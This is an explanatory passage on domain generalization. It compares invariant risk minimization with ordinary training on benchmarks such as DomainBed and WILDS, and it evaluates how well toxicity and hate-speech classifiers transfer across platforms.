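Engineers can also test how well a classifier transfers by holding back a whole environment. In a *leave-one-environment-out test* with $E$ environments, they train $E$ classifiers, each on all environments but one, and test each classifier on the one left out. Researchers who study malicious prompts use the same design, treating each dataset as an environment.

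*Cross-validation inside environments* instead splits the comments at random, so every site contributes to both training and testing. The score measures how well a classifier works on new comments from familiar sites. A feature that is reliable only on those sites improves the score.

The earlier example with scores for threats, "trash" and "sheep" shows the difference. The table compares a classifier trained in the ordinary way on all three scores with one that uses only the threat score. The last column shows how well the final classifiers, trained on both sites, work on the parents' forum, where the environmental mean is $(-2,0)$.

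| Scores used | Cross-validation inside the sites | Leave-one-environment-out | Parents' forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.8% | 67.3% | 28.2% |
| Threats only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Cross-validation within the training sites favours the wrong classifier, but the leave-one-environment-out test correctly favours the one that uses only threats. In that test, a classifier trained on the gaming forum gives "trash" twice the weight of threats. It is right only 67.3% of the time on the newspaper's site, where "trash" carries no information, and the same happens when the two sites are swapped. But 67.3% is still far too optimistic for the parents' forum, where the meaning of "trash" is reversed, because this reversal occurs on neither training site.

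### What a run of passes establishes

Suppose engineers finish a classifier, fix a pass mark such as an error below 10%, and then test it on new sites drawn at random from the population. If the classifier would fail on a share $p$ of the population, it passes on all $k$ test sites with probability $(1-p)^k$. For $p=45\%$ and $k=5$, this probability is about 5%. Five passes out of five therefore rule out a failing share above 45% at 95% confidence, but not a smaller one. In general, if the classifier passes on all $k$ sites, the 95% upper limit on the failing share is $1-0.05^{1/k}$.

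| New sites tested | Limit on failing share if all pass | Limit if all but one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Extra comments from each site show more reliably whether the classifier passes there, but they don't lower these limits. The limits also don't measure how badly the classifier does on the sites where it fails.

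The calculation doesn't involve the shattering dimension because the classifier was fixed before anyone drew the test sites. The calculation no longer applies if engineers also use those sites to train the classifier or tune its settings. A company with data from only five sites therefore has to split them between training and testing. If it trains on three and tests on two, two passes still allow a failing share of 78%.

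A company can sample platforms at random if it has a list of those that matter to it. A firm that sells its filter to 300 websites could draw 54 of them at random and have moderators label a few hundred comments from each. If the filter passed on all 54, the firm could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of its customers' sites. This is slightly fewer than the 59 sites needed for an unlimited population, because the list is finite. The result would cover only the customers on the list at the time of the test, not next year's customers or a new kind of product such as an AI agent.

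Most test collections are made up of platforms that publish their data, have moderators to label it, or already work with the researchers, rather than platforms taken from such a list. These platforms may be larger, better moderated or more often in English than the ones where the filter will be used. If the classifier passes on five of these platforms, it works on those five, but the 45% limit doesn't apply to any wider population.

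The limit doesn't apply to five passes in a leave-one-environment-out test either, even if the sites are random draws. The test trains five different classifiers, each on four sites, and the company will probably deploy a sixth, trained on all five. Any two of the five classifiers share three training sites. Each site also affects all five results, because it is used to test one classifier and train the other four.

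For example, suppose websites are split evenly between two types, and a classifier works only on the type that was in the majority in its training data. All five leave-one-environment-out tests succeed only if the five sites are of the same type, which has a probability of 6.25%. The deployed classifier then fails on half of all websites. A fixed classifier with the same failure rate would pass on five random sites only 3.1% of the time. The leave-one-environment-out test is twice as likely to mislead because the classifier adapts to whichever type the company happened to draw. Its 6.25% chance of misleading exceeds the 5% that the 95% guarantee allows.

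If the sites are random draws, the average score over the five tests is an unbiased estimate of how well classifiers trained on four random sites work on a new one. But the usual standard error, calculated from the spread between the five scores, can make this estimate look more precise than it is, because the formula assumes the scores are independent.

### Bounds from causal assumptions

Causal knowledge can sometimes replace a random sample of environments. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to calculate the highest error that a given classifier could have in an unseen environment. The calculation requires a causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others and which share hidden causes. It also requires a list, for each training environment, of the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the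 new one. A variable's mechanism is the function that determines it from its causes, together with the distribution of its unobserved noise.

Their method searches over all causal models that fit the diagram, reproduce the training data and keep every unlisted mechanism unchanged. The bound is the largest error among the new environments that these models allow:

$$q_{\max}=\max_{\mathcal{M}^1,\ldots,\mathcal{M}^K,\mathcal{M}^*}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}^*}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big].$$

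Here $\mathcal{M}^1$ to $\mathcal{M}^K$ are models of the training environments and $\mathcal{M}^*$ is a model of the new one. The bound is tight, meaning no smaller bound would be valid under the same data and assumptions.

The smallest example has one input bit, a label and a hidden cause that affects both. The new environment shares its label mechanism with one training environment and its input mechanism with the other. A classifier with errors of about 11% and 6% in the two training environments has an error of at most about 18% in any such new environment. Two environments are enough for this guarantee because the assumptions rule out most of the ways a new environment could differ.

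Another example compares three classifiers on a label that depends on ten causes and on a hidden factor that reverses the label 20% of the time. In training, an unstable variable $W$ usually indicates whether the label was reversed. Another variable, $Z$, copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ the rest of the time, and this mechanism doesn't change.

| Variables used | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Error, new environment |
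|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

In the worst new environment the algorithm found, the classifier that uses $W$ had an error of about 90%. The other two classifiers remained accurate in every environment consistent with the assumptions. $Z$ is an effect of the label, so a rule that allowed only causes would discard the best predictor.

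Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the method to Colored MNIST, using a diagram in which only the colouring can change between environments. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all higher than random guessing would give. A classifier trained on grey images had a worst-case error of 25%. The paper's own training method, which repeatedly finds the worst consistent environment and retrains the classifier on all those found, also reached about 25%. But this method was given a diagram that marked colour as unstable, while ordinary training, group DRO and IRM had to discover that from the data.

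The bound depends on the diagram and the list being correct, so if engineers leave out a mechanism that changes, the true error can exceed the bound. The theory also assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, and the practical algorithms approach the true bound only with enough data. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that text and images are difficult to describe this way. For comments, engineers would have to specify how topic, slang, threats and the moderators' decisions affect one another, and which of these relations could differ on the parents' forum. If that forum's moderators may follow rules unlike those of any training site, the mechanism that produces the label belongs on every list, and the bound can rise to 100%.

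## Does invariance training beat ordinary training on real benchmarks?

In large comparisons on real data, IRM and related methods have mostly done no better than ordinary training (ERM). Two benchmarks from 2020 made this widely known, and Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence of an advantage. The reasons are less clear. The methods may not work, or the benchmarks may have too few environments or test a kind of change that IRM was not designed to handle.

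### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested new methods with different networks, datasets and tuning, so a higher score could come from any of these. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, *DomainBed*, and compared ordinary training with eight other methods under the same conditions. On every dataset, they held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others.

They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and test environment, varying the learning rate and, for IRM, a penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100,000, among other settings. They then repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. The accuracies in the table are for settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments.

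| Dataset | What differs between environments | Training environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 2 | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 3 | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 3 | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 3 | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 3 | 47.2% | 47.9% |
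| Rotated MNIST | Rotation of the digits | 5 | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 5 | 41.2% | 35.7% |

IRM and ordinary training are within 1.3 points on every dataset except DomainNet, where IRM is 5.5 points worse. DomainNet is one of the two datasets with the most training environments, so these results provide no evidence that IRM improves as environments are added. But the number of training environments varies very little across the datasets. By the rule of Rosenfeld and colleagues, even five are too few if there are five or more environmental features, and images probably have far more.

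Ordinary training also beat the best published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, it reached 85.7%, while the previous best was 84.5% and many earlier methods had scored about 70%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Some of the earlier methods might improve with the same techniques, so they don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers.

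### How the choice of settings decided the ranking

In practice, one has to choose among the 20 combinations of settings without labelled data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing. The first picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn, picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted environments, and retrains on all the training environments. The third picks the settings that work best in the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, but they included it to see how much better selection could help.

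| Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Held-out training environments | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

These are averages over the seven datasets. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is another method that matches the distribution of features across environments. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule, and IRM beat it only under the rule that uses test data.

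That change in ranking comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without it, IRM's average under the test-environment rule would be nearly two points below ordinary training's. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 10% of the time in one environment, 20% in another and 90% in the third. When the third was the test environment, ordinary training and IRM both scored about 10% under either of the practical rules, because the chosen networks relied on colour. With settings chosen on the test environment, ordinary training scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. So at least one of IRM's 20 combinations worked fairly well, but neither practical rule selected it.

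IRM had no such advantage when either of the other two environments was used for testing. The training data then included the environment with reversed colours, so colour matched the label only 50% or 55% of the time in the pooled data and was little help in predicting it. Ordinary training therefore didn't need an invariance penalty to avoid relying on colour, and both methods scored between 72% and 73.2% when settings were chosen on images from the training environments.

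One way to choose settings for a new environment is to test them on a held-out training environment, but this leaves one fewer for training. Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so each tuning run trains on one, and IRM has no second environment to compare it with. This method can also reject good settings. If the training environments are those with 20% and 90%, a network trained on either one learns to use colour and fails on the other, so the method probably favours settings that make the network learn very little. Ordinary training scored 46.0% with settings chosen this way, compared with 72.7% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them on images from the training environments. The gap was much smaller on the other six datasets, where the averages were 68.7% and 69.5%.

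A company with three websites would have the same difficulty. If it holds out one site to choose $\lambda$, IRM can train on only two, and the best $\lambda$ for two sites may not be the best for three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call a method incomplete if it doesn't come with a rule for choosing its settings.

### WILDS

Koh and colleagues gave IRM a better chance in two ways. Most datasets in their WILDS collection have many more environments than those in DomainBed. They also tuned $\lambda$ and decided when to stop training using validation data that differed from the training data in a similar way to the test data. For the wildlife photographs, for example, the validation images came from camera traps not used for training or testing.

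The table leaves out the toxicity dataset, because it tests on groups of comments already present in training, and the wheat photographs, because IRM doesn't carry over easily to locating objects. The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Environments in the dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | 70.3 | 64.2 |
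| Wealth from satellite images | 46 combinations of country and urban or rural area | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Genetic treatments from cell images | 51 experimental batches | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Land use from satellite images | 80 combinations of year and region | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Animal species in photographs | 323 camera traps | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Thousands of reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
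| Code completion | 8,421 code repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| Properties of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 15.6 |

IRM scored lower than ordinary training on all eight tasks, although the difference on the tissue slides and the wealth estimates was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. IRM's three largest relative drops were on datasets with 51, 323 and 120,084 environments. CORAL and group DRO did little better than IRM. The only improvement over ordinary training on these tasks was CORAL's score of 32.8 on the animal photographs.

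This counts against the idea that IRM only needs more environments, but it isn't a clean test. The molecule dataset has fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average, and each batch in the cell dataset has one sample for each of 1,139 treatments. With so few examples, the sampling error described earlier can make even an invariant feature look unstable. The theory requires many environments with plenty of data in each, but splitting a fixed dataset into more environments leaves less data in each one. The camera traps are a better test because they average more than 600 photographs each, although those photographs cover 182 species, many of them rare. IRM did about half as well as ordinary training there.

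To check whether higher accuracy was possible, Koh and colleagues also included data from the test environments in training. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8% on the cell images and from 32.3% to 48.6% on land use, so ordinary training had not reached the limit of what the network could do. But part of this improvement may come from patterns that hold only in the test environments, which no method could learn without data from them.

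WILDS also makes ordinary training look worse than it would on a random selection of real problems, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets on which it lost a lot of accuracy. They examined several others, including Yelp reviews by new users and the recognition of objects on the road in new locations, but left them out because performance barely dropped. An invariance method can't gain much where ordinary training already works well in new environments.

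### Where the methods fail

A low score in a new environment doesn't show what went wrong. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) separates four possible failures. A moderation filter that does badly on the parents' forum can illustrate them.

In *training set underfitting*, the filter makes many errors even on the sites it trained on. Too strong a penalty could cause this. IRM's score of 8.2 on the cell images looks like an example, but only its training error could confirm it. In *test set inseparability*, the representation has lost the information that distinguishes abusive from acceptable comments on the new forum, so even a classifier refitted on that forum's labels would do badly. In *training-test misalignment*, no single classifier works on both the training sites and the forum, although a separate classifier would work on each. In *classifier non-invariance*,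 a classifier that works on both exists, but training has picked a different one.

A network with a poor representation needs different features, but if only its final classifier is at fault, it can keep its features and change the weights on them. In the paper's experiments, keeping the representation fixed and changing only the classifier improved generalisation significantly, even with the most basic algorithms. This suggests that the networks had often learned useful features but weighted them badly.

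The experiments also measured invariance directly. Many methods produced representations that were invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues had proved that this can happen with a predictor constructed by hand, and these networks reached a similar state through ordinary optimisation. Error in unseen environments tended to be lower when the representation was more invariant there. The paper concludes that an invariant representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in a new environment.

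### When invariance methods should help

Qiao and Low ask when ordinary training should fail. Their answer involves *label noise*, meaning labels that differ from what the features would indicate. This noise can come from moderators' mistakes or from missing information, as when a verdict depended on an earlier comment that the classifier doesn't receive.

The model is a linear classifier with far more input features than training examples. A share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random. A few features are invariant and would predict every label correctly without this noise. A few are environmental and agree with the noise-free label in a share $\gamma$ of the training examples. The rest are irrelevant, but numerous enough that the classifier can use them to memorise individual examples.

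Two kinds of classifier can then fit the training data perfectly. One uses the invariant features and memorises the flipped labels. The other uses the environmental features and memorises every example they get wrong. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so the outcome depends on which of the two needs smaller weights in total. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the environmental classifier has weights no larger than the invariant one's if

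$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{env}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

The left side is how much simpler the environmental features are to use. On the right, $n$ is the number of examples and $C$ is the average difficulty of memorising one.

The environmental classifier has to memorise $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more examples than the invariant one. Suppose the word "trash" gives the correct verdict on 90% of 1,000 comments. Without noise, a classifier that relies on the word has to memorise 100 comments, and the invariant one has to memorise none. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, they have to memorise 300 and 250 respectively. The noise halves the disadvantage of relying on "trash", so a smaller difference in simplicity is enough to make the word the preferred feature. With 10,000 comments and the same noise, the disadvantage would be 500 comments instead of 50, so more data favours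 the invariant features.

Qiao and Low also find that label noise affects IRM, V-REx and group DRO less than ordinary training. Invariance methods should therefore help most when an environmental feature predicts the label very reliably in training, the labels are noisy and the data are limited. Colored MNIST meets the first two conditions, because its colours are highly predictive and some of its labels are flipped.

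In their synthetic experiments, the methods had this advantage, but it didn't consistently lead to better results on real datasets with added label noise. They conjecture that ordinary training fails less severely in practice. The theory mainly concerns changes in the proportions of groups already seen in training, so it is less informative about a new website whose comments are of a new kind.

### Training on one, two, three and six sources

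DomainBed and WILDS compare datasets that differ in much more than their number of environments. Wang and colleagues, whose theory treats each environment as a point in a space of environments, varied that number within each dataset. They used PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG (four sets of digit images), which have four environments each. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on one, two or three environments and tested it on another.

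Another version had six sources, three real and three created with MixStyle, which blends the styles of images from two sources by mixing statistics such as the average and spread of the network's features. Wang and colleagues measured the *gap*, which is the error in the test environment minus the average error in training. They ran each configuration three times.

The gap generally shrank as the number of sources rose, with exceptions in two of the twelve test environments. The gap fluctuated without a clear trend when the test environment was the photographs in PACS, and the number of sources made less difference when it was the clip art in Office-Home. Wang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may resemble one of the other PACS environments and that the clip art may be unlike the other three Office-Home environments. They show the gaps in bar charts without giving numerical values.

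This is evidence that more sources help, but the benefit may come from the extra data rather than the extra environments. Each additional PACS environment adds between 1,670 and 3,929 images, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention keeping the total fixed. The gap can also shrink without any improvement in the new environment. If the test error stays at 20% while the training error rises from 1% to 5%, because a more varied training set is harder to fit, the gap falls from 19 points to 15.

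The increase from three sources to six needs particular caution, because blending doesn't supply three more independent observations of how environments differ. A blend of art and cartoons lies somewhere between the two, like a third website whose word use is halfway between that of the first two. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, such a site doesn't rule out any misleading features. Blending may still help by making the network less sensitive to style.

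All the networks in this experiment used ordinary training, so it does not test whether IRM benefits more than ordinary training from additional environments. The theory predicts that it does once environments outnumber environmental features.

### What pretraining contributes

Almost no one now trains a classifier for images or text from scratch. DomainBed used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for every dataset except the two made of digits. These networks had therefore sometimes been trained on images like those in the environment left out of the final stage of training. On PACS, ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy when photographs were the unseen environment, compared with 88.1% for art, 79.1% for sketches and 77.9% for cartoons. On DomainNet it reached 60.6% on photographs and 12.8% on quick drawings. Quick drawings contain less information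 than photographs, which must explain some of the difference, but the earlier training on photographs probably explains part of it too.

It may also explain the PACS exception in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If the pretrained network already recognised objects in photographs, a second or third source of drawings and paintings would have added little.

Pretraining could also hide a benefit from invariance. A network that has already learned features from a wide range of images only needs to weight them correctly, and ordinary training may be good enough for that. According to several 2022 studies cited by Qiao and Low, the features learned by ordinary training are probably good enough. The improvement from refitting only the classifier in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* also fits this explanation.

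IRM did no better than ordinary training on images of stained tissue and fluorescent cells, or on the molecules in WILDS. ImageNet contains few pictures like these images and is irrelevant to the molecules, so familiarity with the test environments from pretraining can't explain the whole result.

The problem has probably grown since 2020. The web images used to pretrain models almost certainly include sketches, clip art and paintings, so holding out the sketches in PACS may no longer test a new environment. Pretraining helps more with unfamiliar inputs than with unfamiliar labelling rules. For example, a language model trained to moderate a parents' forum has probably already been pretrained on many discussions between parents. It can learn from those discussions that "trash" often means household waste, but not what the forum's moderators remove, because the text usually doesn't include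 their decisions.

### Could these benchmarks have shown a benefit?

IRM sacrifices accuracy in the training environments to try to improve it elsewhere. This can help only if the features it discards would reduce accuracy in the test environment. The earlier example with scores for threats, "trash" and "sheep" shows how much the test environment has to differ from the training ones. On the two training sites, where the two word scores add up to 2 on average for an abusive comment, ordinary training reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the classifier that used only threats.

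Suppose the word scores add up to only 1 on a new site, so the words are half as informative as before. Ordinary training is then right 87.6% of the time and still beats the classifier that uses only threats. That classifier does better only if the sum falls below 0.73, meaning the words have lost almost two thirds of their value as evidence. On any site where the sum is higher, removing an environmental feature lowers accuracy, even though the feature is unstable.

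On most standard benchmarks, environmental features seem to stay predictive enough in new environments for ordinary training to do well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that techniques for raising accuracy in the training environments also worked very well for raising it in new ones. Choosing settings by accuracy in the training environments worked slightly better than choosing them by accuracy in a held-out environment. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, relying on colour raises accuracy in training and lowers it in the reversed environment. If accuracy in old and new environments rises together across all the classifiers one might train, the classifier that is best in training is also best in the new environment, so a method that gives up training accuracy can't do better.

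Defenders of IRM can therefore argue that these benchmarks are poorly suited to testing it. Six of the seven DomainBed datasets seem to involve only covariate shift, under which IRM and ordinary training approach the same predictor, so a tie is expected. Arjovsky and colleagues had also expected IRM to help less when people label an input by looking at it, as they do in most image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question the choice of datasets, asking why a network trained on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons and pointing out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

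This defence is a better explanation for IRM matching ordinary training than for IRM doing worse. IRM was 5.5 points worse than ordinary training on DomainNet and scored less than a third as much on the cell images in WILDS. If the two methods should end up with the same predictor, such gaps point to problems with the penalty or its optimisation. The defence also doesn't address how to choose IRM's settings. Even on Colored MNIST, which was designed to show what IRM can do, IRM scored about 10% in the reversed environment until Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used test data to choose $\lambda$.

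The defence also implies that IRM would be worth using only where environmental features lose most of their predictive value or reverse their correlation with the label. Engineers can't tell from three websites' data whether that will happen on the fourth.

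## Do toxicity and hate-speech classifiers carry over to other platforms?

In comment moderation, the mention of a demographic group could be the kind of feature that invariance methods are designed to ignore. A comment about an ethnic minority is likely to be abusive on a white supremacist forum, but the link is far weaker on a more welcoming forum. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* to motivate what is probably the most direct test of IRM on a safety task.

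### IRM on comments about demographic groups

The test uses Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on online news articles. Annotators rated the comments for toxicity and, for about 450,000 of them, noted which demographic groups the comment was about. Adragna and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of four identities: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and "NeuroDiverse", which covers mental illness and learning disabilities.

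For each identity, comments were selected to form two training environments and one test environment of equal size. Half of the comments in each were toxic, and half were about the identity. In one training environment, 80% of comments were either both toxic and about the identity or neither, compared with 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. These are the same rates as in Colored MNIST, with identity in place of colour. The classifier was a logistic regression on a vector that a pretrained language model computed for each comment.

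| Identity | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| NeuroDiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM was 5 to 10 points more accurate than ordinary training on the test data for three identities and no more accurate for the fourth. Its error rates also differed less between comments about the identity group and other comments. For the Black identity, the average difference was 29.8 points with IRM and 49.6 with ordinary training.

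But guessing would score 50% here, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the identity mentioned in a comment would score about 80%. They based this estimate on the same kind of model trained on comments that mention no identity. It may be too high if comments about identities are harder to judge. Even so, IRM's score fell from 80.6% in training to 58.1% in the test, which suggests that it still relied heavily on the identity.

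A second experiment confirms that the IRM penalty had some effect. Adragna and colleagues explicitly marked each input to show whether the comment was about the identity. For the Black identity, test accuracy fell to 38.8% with ordinary training but only to 56.0% with IRM.

Adragna and colleagues used test data to choose their settings, as in the original Colored MNIST experiments. They tried 50 random combinations, discarded those that overfitted, and picked the one with the highest accuracy on the training and test environments together.

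### Comment length as an invariant feature

Adragna and colleagues then looked for the feature that IRM had used instead of the identity. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. With the sum, IRM scored 62.3% in the test environment. With the average, it scored 50.0% in both training and test, which suggests that it had no stable feature to use. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the average scored 12.0% in the test environment, close to the 10% expected from a classifier that uses only the identity.

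Comment length is therefore the best candidate for the feature IRM relied on. The evidence is less direct for the main experiment, which used a different representation of the text.

Length isn't a reason for removing a comment, but it appeared invariant because it had much the same relation to toxicity in both training environments. Both were artificial selections from one source, made to differ only in how often toxicity and the identity went together. That difference was enough to show that the identity was unreliable, but a third selection from the same source with a rate of 70% wouldn't have shown the same for length. A set of tweets might have, because Twitter limits their length, and Adragna and colleagues expect their classifier to do worse on tweets for this reason.

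They suggest that sections of a large forum such as Reddit could serve as natural environments, since topics and opinions differ between them. This would be closer to the problem a company faces when it has comments from several websites, but they didn't test it.

### CivilComments and the benefit of balancing

The CivilComments task in WILDS uses the same source but measures accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. It is the only WILDS dataset on which IRM, CORAL and group DRO all clearly beat ordinary training. Qiao and Low later made a version with two environments and four groups, based only on whether a comment mentions the Black identity. Comments that went against the usual relation between that identity and toxicity were twice as common in one environment as in the other.

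| Method | Worst-group accuracy, WILDS | Worst-group accuracy, two environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 65.6% | not tested |
| IRM | 66.3% | 60.3% |
| V-REx | not tested | 64.5% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 73.3% |

IRM's 10-point lead in WILDS comes from how comments are sampled during training, not from invariance. Koh and colleagues explain that their versions of IRM and CORAL do better because they sample comments from the rarer group more often. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, with no invariance penalty, raised accuracy to 69.2%. Tuning also selected the smallest IRM penalty available.

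In the version with two environments, IRM was nine points worse than ordinary training. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 4.5 points, but showed no sign of an advantage. When Qiao and Low gave the methods the four groups themselves, ordinary training reached 89.8%, IRM 89.2% and group DRO 91.9%. Their version of ordinary training weights all environments equally, so it probably benefited from the same kind of balancing.

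*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a worst-group accuracy on CivilComments 4% above the best WILDS baseline. Its method, Fish, favours updates to the network that reduce the loss in several environments at once. Like the other CivilComments results, this doesn't measure transfer to a new source.

### Audits across datasets

A classifier is usually much less accurate on a dataset from another source. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) tested several hate-speech models on each other's test sets. The models performed about equally well on their own data, but none transferred well to any other dataset. The paper suggests that this was because the datasets shared too few words or because different kinds of hate speech have different indicators.

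Transfer depends strongly on the kind of abuse. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) trained a classifier on toxic comments from Wikipedia and tested it on tweets. The classifier caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, including all of those on an explicitly offensive topic. However, the paper concludes that the Wikipedia data are poorly suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets. The classifier also wrongly flagged 74% of the acceptable tweets on the explicitly offensive topic. Such tweets were rare, but this suggests that the classifier transferred partly because it tended to flag crude language.

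A classifier can also score well on a second dataset because researchers collected both datasets in similar ways. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, describes two Twitter datasets where classifiers trained on either one worked well on the other, probably because the datasets' creators had used similar search terms. These two datasets may not count as two separate environments. The review found too little consistency between studies to say which properties of a dataset help a classifier transfer.

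Classifiers may transfer poorly partly because the share of hateful posts differs between datasets. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) resampled its datasets to 30% hate because such differences can affect transfer. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) calls class imbalance the decisive variable for transfer between languages, but its evidence comes from only three languages. If class frequencies explain part of a drop in accuracy, adjusting the classifier's threshold may recover some of the loss without changing its features.

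Despite these results, *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) finds that many studies still focus on one platform or one language.

### PEACE, CATCH and HATE-WATCH

Three related methods aim to work on new platforms after training on only one. They differ in what they assume stays the same.

Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) assume in *PEACE* that sentiment and aggression signal hate on every platform. They use two language models that other researchers had trained to detect these cues. The models' attention scores show which words matter for sentiment or aggression, and the hate classifier gives those words more weight.

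*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduces CATCH, a method that assumes platforms differ in whom people attack, while the basic properties of hate stay the same. CATCH splits the representation of a post into a part that identifies the target, such as a religion or gender, and a part that predicts hate. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the post from both parts, which helps keep the network from discarding information. Each training post must be labelled with its target.

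*Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) presents HATE-WATCH, which relies on the same assumption but infers the targets. It gives more weight to confident guesses and makes the representations of posts with the same inferred target more similar.

The table gives averages calculated from the published macro-F1 scores. "Same platform" means testing on new posts from the training dataset, and "other platforms" covers every pair of different datasets.

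| Method | Datasets, each used alone for training | Same platform | Other platforms | Best baseline on other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEACE | Gab, Reddit, Wikipedia, Facebook, and a mix of Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 (HateXplain) |
| CATCH | Gab, Reddit, Twitter, YouTube | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 (PEACE) |
| HATE-WATCH | Gab, Reddit, X, YouTube | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.58 (PEACE) |

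HateXplain is a language model trained on posts from Twitter and Gab with human explanations of why they are hateful. Another baseline, HateBERT, was trained on about 1.5 million Reddit messages from communities suspended for promoting hate. HateBERT's average score on other platforms was 0.64 in the PEACE comparison, 0.61 in CATCH and 0.55 in HATE-WATCH.

PEACE had the highest score on 16 of its 20 platform pairs, and CATCH on 11 of its 12. HATE-WATCH's published average is 0.66, compared with 0.65 for PEACE and 0.63 for HateBERT, but that average includes same-platform scores. The tables don't show how much scores varied between training runs, so leads of two or three points could partly be due to chance.

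All three methods still scored between 0.15 and 0.24 lower on another platform. Harder test sets can't explain this drop, because each dataset serves as a test set equally often in both averages. Differences in class frequencies may contribute. In the CATCH experiments, for example, 75.5% of the Gab posts were hateful, compared with 26.5% of the tweets.

### Invariance assumed from one platform

Sheth and colleagues couldn't have learned from the training data that sentiment, aggression or the other supposed properties of hate are invariant across platforms, because the hate labels came from a single dataset each time. They took these assumptions from psychology, social science and earlier studies of how targets vary between platforms. This is a legitimate way to make up for missing environments, but the classifier's reliability then depends on whether the assumptions are correct.

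The assumption behind PEACE is open to doubt. Sheth and colleagues themselves say that users may express hate through sarcasm on strict platforms and more openly on lenient ones. If so, aggression is a weaker sign of hate where the rules are strict. PEACE also made more errors on Facebook posts that were offensive than on those that called for violence, and the offensive posts tended to express hate more indirectly. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models, whose representations separate explicit hate well but group implicit hate with harmless posts.

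The cues seem to help. When Sheth and colleagues trained on Reddit or Gab, removing both cues reduced scores on other platforms by 5% to 13%. But the models that supply the cues were already trained on many social media posts, so PEACE indirectly used data from more than one platform. The improvement could come from this extra data as well as from the stability of sentiment and aggression across platforms.

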